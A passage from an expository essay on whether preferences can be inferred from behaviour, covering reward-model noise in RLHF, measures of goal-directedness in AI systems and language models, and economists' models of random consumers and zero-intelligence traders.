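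An example shows how such a small error can do so much damage. A man has no interest in a country cottage, and his γ is 0.90 per day, but an observer believes it is 0.91. At the observer's γ, one reward function that fits the man's behaviour gives a reward of 910 for arriving at the cottage and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the next day. The penalty counts for 910 on arrival, so the two cancel and the man should be indifferent to the cottage. At his real γ, the penalty counts for only 900, and every visit seems to be worth 10. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes each visit seem to be worth 10,000, which may outweigh everything else in his life, yet the function still fits his behaviour at 0.91.

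Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed reward functions might avoid the worst cases, though it is hard to be sure the restriction doesn't exclude the true function. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so observers are likely to get γ wrong by more than 0.01. Some evidence suggests the danger is practical. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

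All these results measure the distance from a true reward function. John has no such function, so a more accurate model of how rewards produce behaviour would have no true function to converge on.

### People who compare chatbot answers

The largest use of the two-option rule is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People known as annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score R, so that

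P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Even if an annotator has no preference between two responses, the formula turns their choice into a difference in score.

Developers rarely show an annotator the same item twice, so most datasets can't be used to measure how often people contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified two that can, PRISM and PluriHarms, which contain ratings out of 100 that one person gave to identical or very similar material. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two were at least 15 points apart, as were 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of those in PluriHarms. One annotator gave the same exchange, a greeting followed by an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated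 the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these reflected no preference, and that in 14 the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. They judged by the content, reasoning that a routine greeting gives no one reason for a strong opinion. That is plausible, but a rating also depends on how someone uses the scale, and a person with no settled idea of what 50 means may still know which of two answers is better.

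Comparisons avoid this difficulty, but they don't look very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had originally called one response "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches were probably ties rather than reversals. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the prompts came from the participants' own chat histories, where one would most expect firm opinions.

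Very different people could produce that 68 percent. Ignoring ties, if everyone favoured one response in each pair with fixed odds of 80 to 20, they would make the same choice at both sittings 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. If they instead had an unshakeable view on 36 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, the figure would be 0.36 + 0.64/2, again 68 percent. A third sitting wouldn't help, because in both cases people would choose the same side all three times in 52 percent of pairs. The predictions would first differ at a fourth sitting, with people choosing the same side all four times in 41 percent of pairs in the first case and 44 percent in the second. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' complaint that random utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from none.

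Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in several datasets from the data, without going back to the annotators. Its estimates for two widely used datasets are 39 percent for HH-RLHF and 48 percent for SHP, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The estimate is below 4 percent for HelpSteer and below 2 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF. A low estimate does not mean that the comparisons were easy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that the average probability of preferring one response is near one half in a dataset it calls PKU, presumably PKU-SafeRLHF or a close relative.

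A label that looks wrong may also be somebody's sincere opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which annotators disagree because the wording is ambiguous or their values differ. If 60 percent of annotators firmly prefer A and 40 percent firmly prefer B, the pooled data give A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The lead would be the same if every annotator were a weighted John with odds of 60 to 40.

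### What the reward model does with the noise

Purely random label flips shrink the preferred option's lead, but they can't reverse the order while they affect fewer than half the labels. Suppose nine in ten careful annotators prefer A, which gives it a lead of ln 9 = 2.20. If chance flips 39 percent of the labels, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.39 = 59 percent and its lead to 0.36. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. A few simple Johns among the annotators would mostly mean that developers need more data.

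This reasoning assumes many labels for each comparison, or a reward model that averages well over similar comparisons. With a single label, the best-fitting gap between two responses is infinite, and a large enough reward model can memorise labels that were given by chance. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that reward models tend to do this, and that label errors are more common for complex or ambiguous prompts because people disagree more about them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs expressing opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as the format of the text.

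Collecting several votes per comparison helps only if developers keep the count, because a majority label is the same whether the vote was three to two or five to nothing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares models trained on majority labels with models trained on vote shares, and with models that estimate both an average and a spread for each score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution. It first discards self-contradictory labels, then treats the remaining disagreement as real.

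Noise that is biased in one direction is more serious, because more data won't remove it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, since someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

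Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that a richer model could account for all this, for instance by giving each annotator a separate β. This would work for simple John, whose β would come out near 0 because his answers bear no relation to the scores that fit everyone else. But someone with firm and unusual tastes might also get a β near 0, or a negative one, and the model would then discount a real opinion as noise. Their own reply is that a missing preference, an unstable one and a misread question need different treatment, which a single measure of noise can't provide.

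Asking annotators the same question again separates those who hold an unusual preference from those who choose at random, because those who hold the preference will repeat their answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes a check of this kind and finds that it usually works better than comparing annotators with an expert, especially when preferences are close to even. Indecision may also show the first time an annotator answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. The same study found no general tendency to favour whichever response came first.

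Repeating the same comparisons wouldn't identify every annotator without preferences. If John's random generator were weighted to pick the longer response nine times in ten, he would agree with himself 82 percent of the time, more often than the ten participants who compared answers to their own questions.

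## Tests for telling a goal from a process without one

If an annotator such as John chooses with a generator that favours long answers, an observer who wants to catch him has to find out whether his choices serve a goal. AI researchers have proposed several tests for this, mostly because they worry that machines will acquire goals nobody gave them. They usually try the tests on programs that move around a small grid, but the same ideas work on John.

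### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* is a utility function plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best step towards satisfying it. They borrow the contrast from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we may treat something as wanting things when this helps us predict it.

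A system can be described as having a goal or as a device, and either description can be the better one. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict. Describing the neural network that picks moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

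The test starts by giving each description a probability of one half, then applies Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / (P(record | agent) + P(record | device))

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, except when it makes an error, with probability ε. A device's next step depends only on its last step and what is in front of it. Orseau and colleagues average over all four balloons and all values of ε to get P(record | agent), and over all possible odds of each step in each situation to get P(record | device).

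The table shows how badly each description predicted five paths. Each figure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the description gave to the whole path, measured in nats, so lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
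| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap of almost 7 nats for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's behaviour, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The random path is that of simple John in a maze. The test gives a 92 percent probability that he is a device, but giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either description. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates it is given. If "moves at random" had been a third candidate, with all three equally probable at the start, it would have ended at about 95 percent.

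A device may have even odds in every situation, so the random walker is a device. But he has little effect on an average that includes countless devices with strong habits. He even seemed to have a habit, because he went right all four times he faced a wall after moving up.

The result also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues picked four by hand, and a longer list could lead the test to classify John as an agent. If the list included complete indifference, a utility function with the same value everywhere, every step would be a best step. Since their agents choose evenly among best steps, an indifferent agent that made no errors would move exactly as John does. At the other extreme, the list could include the goal of following exactly the path the triangle took, much like the greedy pair of Mindermann and Armstrong. One version of the test guards against such goals by doubling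 the penalty for a long utility function. The theory doesn't establish that double is the right amount, and the penalty also applies to complicated but real goals.

The test must also allow for changes of mind. In one run the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. A model of an agent with a single goal predicts this badly (92.1 nats), worse than a model of a device (64.5), but a model of an agent that may switch goals does much better (30.3). Each switch adds a penalty that grows slowly with the length of the record. At step 100, with four possible goals, the penalty is about 6 nats, whereas treating the step as pure chance adds only ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Describing John as a man who changes his mind every day therefore scores worse than describing him as random. The greedy pair loses for the same reason, but only because the test assumes that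 people's wishes seldom change.

Real errors fit this scheme less well. A club player who loses to a grandmaster is trying to win, but his bad moves come from what he fails to see, and they don't look like good moves with random slips mixed in.

### How much better than chance

Pure chance, the candidate missing from the balloon experiments, is the standard of comparison in *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it by how much better a utility function predicts someone's choices than chance does. They take a utility function and consider every level of skill at satisfying it. For each level they use the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice this policy is the Boltzmann choice rule, with β standing for skill. The score is

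MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(choice | β) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. The best β predicts this with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

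Simple John scores exactly zero, whatever utility function the observer tries. To score weighted John, the observer has to search for the utility function that predicts him best. The Boltzmann rule can reproduce any odds between three activities, so the score works out as

MEG = ln 3 + Σ p × ln p

With probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, this is 1.099 − 1.030, or about 0.07 nats per choice. With probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, it is 0.20 nats, slightly more than the mouse's score for running to the cheese four times in five.

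MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A hundred choices by weighted John at 50, 30 and 20 percent provide about 6.9 nats, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. The observer would be right to reject equal probabilities but wrong to infer a goal, because the comparison did not include a random generator with unequal probabilities. Even simple John scores zero only if the observer knows his true probabilities. A utility function fitted to his earlier record of 14, 9 and 7 choices scores 0.04.

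A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get a score of 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. This wouldn't help when the utility function is unknown, because an observer could always choose one that rewards avoiding cheese.

The score depends heavily on what the observer takes the goal to be about. If the goal can be about the acts themselves, anyone who always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer goals about the state of the world. In John's case the two kinds of goal are hard to separate, since picking flowers is both what he does and what he would supposedly want.

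One test of the measure used a grid of 40 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the program towards the cliff. The best-fitting utility function scored 26.1 over a whole run when the program departed from the best policy 10 percent of the time, 2.9 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. In another experiment, enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered the score of a perfect policy for that goal from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies reach an easier goal and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence of trying.

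Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of arriving at a policy. They take the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it, and divide this by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy directly at random. The two draws closely resemble two versions of John's childhood, one in which he gets a random ranking and pursues it, and another in which he gets a randomly chosen fixed act for every situation.

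The ratio is hard to calculate exactly, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate it from 10,000 small artificial worlds, half with policies solved for a reward and half with random policies. The best clue was whether the policy stayed in one place. Policies solved for a reward tend to move to places with more options, while random ones often get stuck. This clue works better for mazes than for people, who often stay in one place because they want to.

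### Changing what the acts lead to

All these scores are based on what a system does while the world stays the same. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this can make an accident look like a goal. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet the definition, because it would change the price if customers became more sensitive to it.

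In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right square 90 percent of the time and in the left square otherwise, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left if the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, or if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice now carries the mouse the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that merely turns right will keep doing so after either change. For the test to work, the mouse has to know about the change, which the experimenter can arrange by letting it learn over many trials.

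The same test works in John's garden. Suppose the left gate leads to a flower meadow, the middle one to a hammock and the right one to a yard full of cats. Every day the generator picks a gate, and John goes through it. The observer then swaps the meadow and the cats and tells John. The table also includes the John whose childhood draws fixed a ranking with flowers at the top, the John whose draws fixed a routine, and the noisily rational man, who has the same odds as weighted John but actually likes flowers best and cats least.

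| Person | MEG per choice (nats) | Left gate before the swap | Left gate after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple John | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Weighted John (60, 30, 10) | 0.20 | 60% | 60% |
| Noisily rational man | 0.20 | 60% | 10% |
| John with a ranking | 1.10 | 100% | 0% |
| John with a routine | 1.10 | 100% | 100% |

Weighted John now meets the cats on six days in ten and does nothing about it. Ten days of observation are nearly enough to distinguish him from the noisily rational man. If an observer concludes that anyone who takes the left gate on at least four of those days is following a generator, they will misclassify the noisily rational man 1.3 percent of the time and weighted John 5.5 percent of the time.

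The original story is harder because the generator picks activities, not gates. On a day when it selects flowers, John will presumably look for the meadow and take whichever gate leads there. His choice of gate changes with the swap, so he counts as an agent under the test. This is correct about that afternoon's walk, since he is trying to reach flowers. To find out whether flowers matter to him, the observer has to change the consequences of picking them, for example by planting a kind that gives him a rash.

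A negative result shows only that John doesn't respond to the consequences the observer has tried. A man who is exactly indifferent also ignores the swap, although he would respond to money. So Kenton and colleagues require that the model include something the agent cares about, or a step toward it, and that the experiment change which policy is best.

The test can also detect a goal where there is none. Suppose the observer repaints the gates during the swap, and John's generator happens to pick green ones more often. His choices will change, although he has no interest in where the gates lead. Kenton and colleagues check for this by cutting the link between the act and its effects and repeating the test. If all three gates lead to the same empty field, someone who wants flowers has no reason to react to news about the meadow, but the generator will still pick green more often.

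With habits and designed objects, we have to decide whether to look for adaptation only in the thing itself or also in the process that produced it. If a heater starts to cool the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which would change their policy only if retrained. The John with a routine fails the test because a lottery gave him the routine. If his mother had taught him to pick flowers because she wanted some in the house, mother and son together would pass.

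Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always do what is best for them, and they must choose between equally good policies in a fixed order so that they don't switch without a reason. The noisily rational man breaks both assumptions, so the observer has to compare frequencies, as in the ten days above, and the proof no longer applies.

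The swap shows whether a person's choices depend on their consequences at all, and someone whose choices don't depend on them is much more like John than like the nurse. But it doesn't overcome Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem either, because the observer in the theorem already knows what John would do after the swap.

MacDermott and colleagues raise another difficulty. The procedure requires someone to label certain variables as *mechanisms*, meaning rules by which one thing affects another, such as how slippery the ice is. The same mouse can be modelled with or without those labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. MEG avoids this problem and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. But they admit that MEG may be unreliable when circumstances change, and suggest that applying it to experiments like the swap might fix this.

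### Language models, which choose by lot

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and software usually draws one of them at random. Like weighted John, it therefore has a random generator at the point of choice. But the model's odds depend on the whole text so far, so they can change if that text includes the news that two gates have changed places. Someone who chooses at random is therefore like John only if their odds also ignore what the options lead to.

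MacDermott and colleagues warn that it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text, for the same reason that a goal about one's own acts is too easy to find. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, give models a goal and check how fully they use their abilities to pursue it. The formula is

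GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full use of its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The heights vary between 5 and 10 centimetres, and each measurement is slightly wrong, so a careful model will measure every block several times. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres tall on average and the two tallest make 17. A model that is able to find the two tallest but averages 16 scores 0.5. A model that can't measure well may still score 1 if it does its best. Everitt and colleagues work out what each model is capable of by testing the parts of the task separately.

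Unlike MEG, this measure detects that weighted John has no goal. If he picks block A most of the time, his score is zero, because the heights change each round and block A is no taller than the others on average. Like the swap, changing the heights breaks any accidental match between his odds and the goal.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

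The experimenters supplied the goal here, so the scores don't show whether a model has preferences of its own. Persistence isn't a reliable sign either. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took before answering, but they point out that a language model can get stuck repeating itself, which raises the count just as effort does.

Xu and Rivera looked at models' internal activity instead. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some versions got feedback on a single random token in each text, and others on every token. A classifier learned to use the internal activity to distinguish the two kinds, and it still could when the models had trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat single-token feedback as a counterpart of rare rewards, which call for planning. The experiment shows that this kind of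 training leaves a trace in the model, which is far from showing that the model has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, report that a similar test failed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. They conclude that such networks don't directly encode goals, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. The result is a good reason to distrust classifying networks by their raw weights, but it doesn't show that the two groups were indistinguishable, since anyone could presumably have told them apart by giving each network a few examples to sort.

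### Whether the answer depends on the observer

The result for John depended on whether the observer watched his choice of gate or his choice of activity. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency involves choices like this, which the paper calls a reference frame. It starts from a common definition, by which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that the observer must decide what counts as meeting each condition. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless some principle rules this out.

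The boundary matters most for John. One cited example is a learning program whose random number generator can be placed on either side of the boundary. If John's generator is part of him, he is the source of his own acts but has no goal. If it is outside him, he is more like a servant who is told "flowers" each morning and competently finds the meadow. Both descriptions are accurate, and each explains one of the two results at the gates.

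Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They establish that the frame can change the answer, but it's less clear that they are right to call the choice of frame arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or from the platform, but to work out when she will reach London, we need the speed measured from the platform. Someone who wants to please John has a similar reason to count the generator as part of him, because they need to know whether anything would be better for him than anything else. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that we might choose a frame by its usefulness. Once the observer has chosen the gates and the swap, it is a fact that weighted John keeps going left.

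Rajcic and Søgaard go further and say that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples support only a weaker claim. In one, a mouse lives in a grid without cheese, where wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and they object that the definition behind MEG would count it as pursuing cheese. But the mouse's score is zero whatever it does, as they mention in a footnote. MacDermott and colleagues interpret such a score as a lack of evidence, which makes sense because nobody can find out whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a place where there isn't any.

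In another example, two mice compete for the same cheese, so each has to guess what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of people, who spend much of their time guessing about each other, but the difficulty of calculating a quantity doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or any food, or to stop another mouse from getting it. The John with a ranking might want flowers, or the walk to the meadow, or something yellow. An observer can test any one of these by changing one thing, such as putting flowers on his kitchen table and seeing whether he still goes out. But there will always be more possibilities than experiments, so the observer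 can never state John's goal completely. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. For John, observers would report which consequences they changed, whether John knew about the changes, and whether he then chose differently.

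## Random consumers in economics and the tests they pass

Economists had a version of simple John decades before anyone asked what an AI would make of him. Gary Becker's 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" describes shoppers who have a budget but no tastes, and who buy whatever a random mechanism picks from the things they can afford. Becker found that the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises, would still hold if everybody shopped like this.

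### Throwing darts at a budget

Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on two goods, x and y. A unit of y costs $1 and a unit of x costs p dollars, so if he spends everything, his purchases lie on the line px + y = 100. *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) compares Becker's shopper to someone throwing a dart at this line. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on it, the average purchase is at the midpoint, which is 50/p units of x. That is 50 units at a price of $1, 25 at $2 and 12.5 at $4.

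Suppose a shopper has tastes and wants to make √(xy) as large as possible. Two sums that add up to $100 have the largest product when they are equal, so she spends $50 on each good whatever the prices. She also buys 50 units of x at $1 and 25 at $2. A shop that knows only its average sales can't tell a thousand customers like her from a thousand dart throwers.

The dart doesn't have to be fair, because Peck shows that any fixed distribution of darts produces averages that fit some utility function of the same family, called Cobb-Douglas. If weighted John's generator has him spend an average of 70 percent of his money on x, he will buy an average of 70 units at $1 and 35 at $2, as would someone maximising x^0.7 × y^0.3. He doesn't have to spend all his money either. If he picks any affordable combination with equal probability, including those that leave him with change, he buys an average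 of about 33 units at $1 and 17 at $2.

The odds have to stay the same when prices change. A generator with $100 that spent 20 percent of it on x at $1 and 60 percent at $2 would buy 20 units at the lower price and 30 at the higher one.

*Law of Demand and Stochastic Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general proof. It covers shoppers who follow a form of the Boltzmann choice rule, including those who choose at random with equal odds. When the price of a good rises, these shoppers buy less of it on average, provided that they buy more of it when they get richer and never choose a basket when they could have had more of everything. The second condition restricts their choices slightly, as tastes normally would, but someone can meet it just by spending all his money.

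Becker also considered shoppers at the other extreme, who try to buy exactly what they bought last time. Suppose the price of x rises from $1 to $2 while y stays at $1, and everyone's budget rises from $100 to $150, so that a basket of 50 units of each good is still just affordable. A shopper who used to buy 30 units of x and 70 of y needs $130 and can buy the same basket again. One who bought 80 of x and 20 of y would need $180, and can't afford more than 75 units of x even if he gives up y altogether. Only shoppers who bought more than 50 units of x have to change what they buy, so average purchases of x fall. The dart throwers' average also falls, from 50 units to 37.5.

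### What the average hides

Peck simulated 14 dart throwers in a spreadsheet. When the price of x fell from $2 to $1, four of them bought less of it, the first going from 42 units to 23. When the price rose from $2 to $4, another four bought more. So 8 of the 14 broke the law of demand at least once, which is close to the expected number, since each had a 48 percent chance of doing so. In a larger run, the dart throwers bought an average of 43 units at $1, 23 at $2 and 15 at $4.

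Peck takes this to show that economists are mostly interested in averages, such as how much less people smoke when cigarettes cost more, and are not bothered by individual exceptions. That is reasonable when estimating how many cigarettes a tax will stop people buying, but less so when estimating how the tax affects smokers' welfare, because economists usually do that by assuming that purchases reflect what people want.

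In the two-good example, an economist who thinks the average shopper maximises √(xy) will calculate that, after the price of x doubles, the shopper needs about $141 to be as well off as she was with $100. The economist will count the extra $41 as the harm done by the price rise. But the sales records would be the same if the customers had no tastes and chose at random, and in that case the price rise would have done them no harm that this figure could measure.

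The statistician Cosma Shalizi draws this conclusion in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post in which he calls Becker's article brilliant and wiser than its author. Becker meant to defend the usual assumption that consumers are rational by showing that its predictions about markets would hold even if it were false. Shalizi replies that it is strange to keep an assumption because it makes no difference to the predictions. He compares it to assuming that utility is purple, which would make no difference either.

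Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, make a similar argument about the claim that markets are good for people. In their example, a buyer would pay up to $5,000 for a car and its owner would accept anything from $4,000. If they agree on $4,500, each is $500 better off by their own reckoning. This holds only if the two figures express what the car is worth to each of them. If the figures are random, the sale can still happen at $4,500, but there is no reason to think it made anyone better off. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer conclude that economists who accept Becker's result can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal.

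Becker's result removes one common piece of evidence that real shoppers have tastes, because we should expect a falling demand curve whether or not they have them. It does not show that shoppers lack tastes.

### Where prices come from

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied to Becker within months. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, he accepted that random shoppers would respond to a change in price but objected that Becker had not explained why the price changed. Kirzner held that prices move towards a level that balances supply and demand because people notice that their plans have failed and make better ones. For example, a buyer who goes home empty-handed offers more next time. Random shoppers would not make this adjustment because they don't learn from failed purchases.

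Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, objects that Becker has moved the rationality from shoppers to firms. The shoppers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them, presumably firms that watch what sells and react sensibly. Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet make a stronger objection in their introduction to a later edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), arguing that Becker's consumers must be pursuing objectives after all.

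That stronger form seems wrong about the dart throwers. They buy less of a good when its price rises because they can't afford more. The version about prices is harder to answer. Becker replied in 1963, but Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer write that he did not address this difficulty. They suspect he was relying on an old device of economic theory, an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices until supply matches demand.

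Thirty years later, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the auctioneer with a market in which traders named their own prices. They compared people with computer programs that named prices at random and had no strategy or memory. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, who were business students in half of the comparison and programs in the other half. The experimenters gave every buyer a value for each unit of an imaginary good and every seller a cost. A buyer who paid 70 for a unit worth 100 to him made a profit of 30. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer at any time, and when a bid met an offer, the two traded at whichever price had come first.

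The programs drew their prices from the whole numbers between 1 and 200. Some could name any of these prices, even at a loss, while others could not bid above their value or offer below their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is the traders' total profit as a share of the maximum possible. Ladley reports that the students and the restricted programs both came close to 99 percent. The unrestricted programs reached no more than about 90 percent, and their prices did not settle.

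An example shows why the restriction helps so much. Suppose a seller offers a unit at 50, and two buyers value it at 100 and 60. About half of the first buyer's random bids will be high enough to get it, but fewer than one in five of the second buyer's will. The unit therefore tends to go to the buyer who values it more, though neither has tried to outbid the other. The restriction also prevents anyone from losing money, so every trade adds to the total gains from trade.

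Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency comes mainly from the market's rules, not the traders' intelligence. This partly answers Kirzner, because the traders now set the prices and no auctioneer is needed. But Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the restricted programs' prices miss the balancing level by an amount that can be calculated in advance. The markets in the original experiment were roughly symmetric.

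Suppose every buyer values a unit at 100, every seller has a cost of 50, and there are many more sellers than buyers. Competing sellers will push the price down to about 50. The random programs will trade at prices anywhere between 50 and 100, since they don't learn that cheaper offers are available. Efficiency can still be 100 percent, because each sale creates a gain of 50, however buyer and seller divide it. Cliff and Bruten gave their programs a very simple way of learning from the prices they heard, and the results came much closer to those of human traders. So Kirzner seems to have been right that traders must learn something for prices to reach the competitive level, though very little learning is enough.

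For an observer looking for preferences, the restriction matters more than the dispute about prices. A program that never pays more than a unit is worth to it has a crude preference, unlike simple John, whose choices don't depend on what anything is worth. The experimenters supplied that preference, along with the values they used to calculate efficiency. If the traders had no values, nobody could say what share of the possible gains they had made.

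Random models have since done well with data from real markets, too. Ladley cites work by Farmer and colleagues on the London Stock Exchange, in which orders to buy and sell arrive at random at rates taken from the data. The model accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller asks. Gode and Sunder studied legal price limits that are too loose to stop anyone trading at the usual price. Such limits still affect human traders, and economists had thought this was because people changed their strategies. But five of the seven known effects also appeared in markets of random programs, which have no strategies to change. Because random models can reproduce so much of this market data, the data are poor evidence that human traders want things, though they presumably do.

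### Catching one person in a contradiction

Averages won't settle the matter, so an observer has to look at what one person does. Economists can do this without knowing what is in the person's mind. In the revealed preference approach, which Paul Samuelson developed to base utility on observable behaviour, someone who buys one thing when they could have bought another has revealed a preference for the first. Critics have called this a tautology, but it does require that a person's revealed preferences not contradict each other, and a person can fail that test.

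The simplest check is whether someone's choices between pairs of options are *transitive*, meaning that they don't form a cycle. John chooses between flowers and sleep, then between sleep and cats, then between flowers and cats. If he tosses a coin each time, there are eight equally likely patterns of choice and only two form a cycle, so he passes 75 percent of the time.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A coin tosser can produce 2 to the power of n(n − 1)/2 patterns, and n! of them (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1) correspond to a ranking. The probability of passing is

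n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

| Options | Pairs | Coin tosser passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% |

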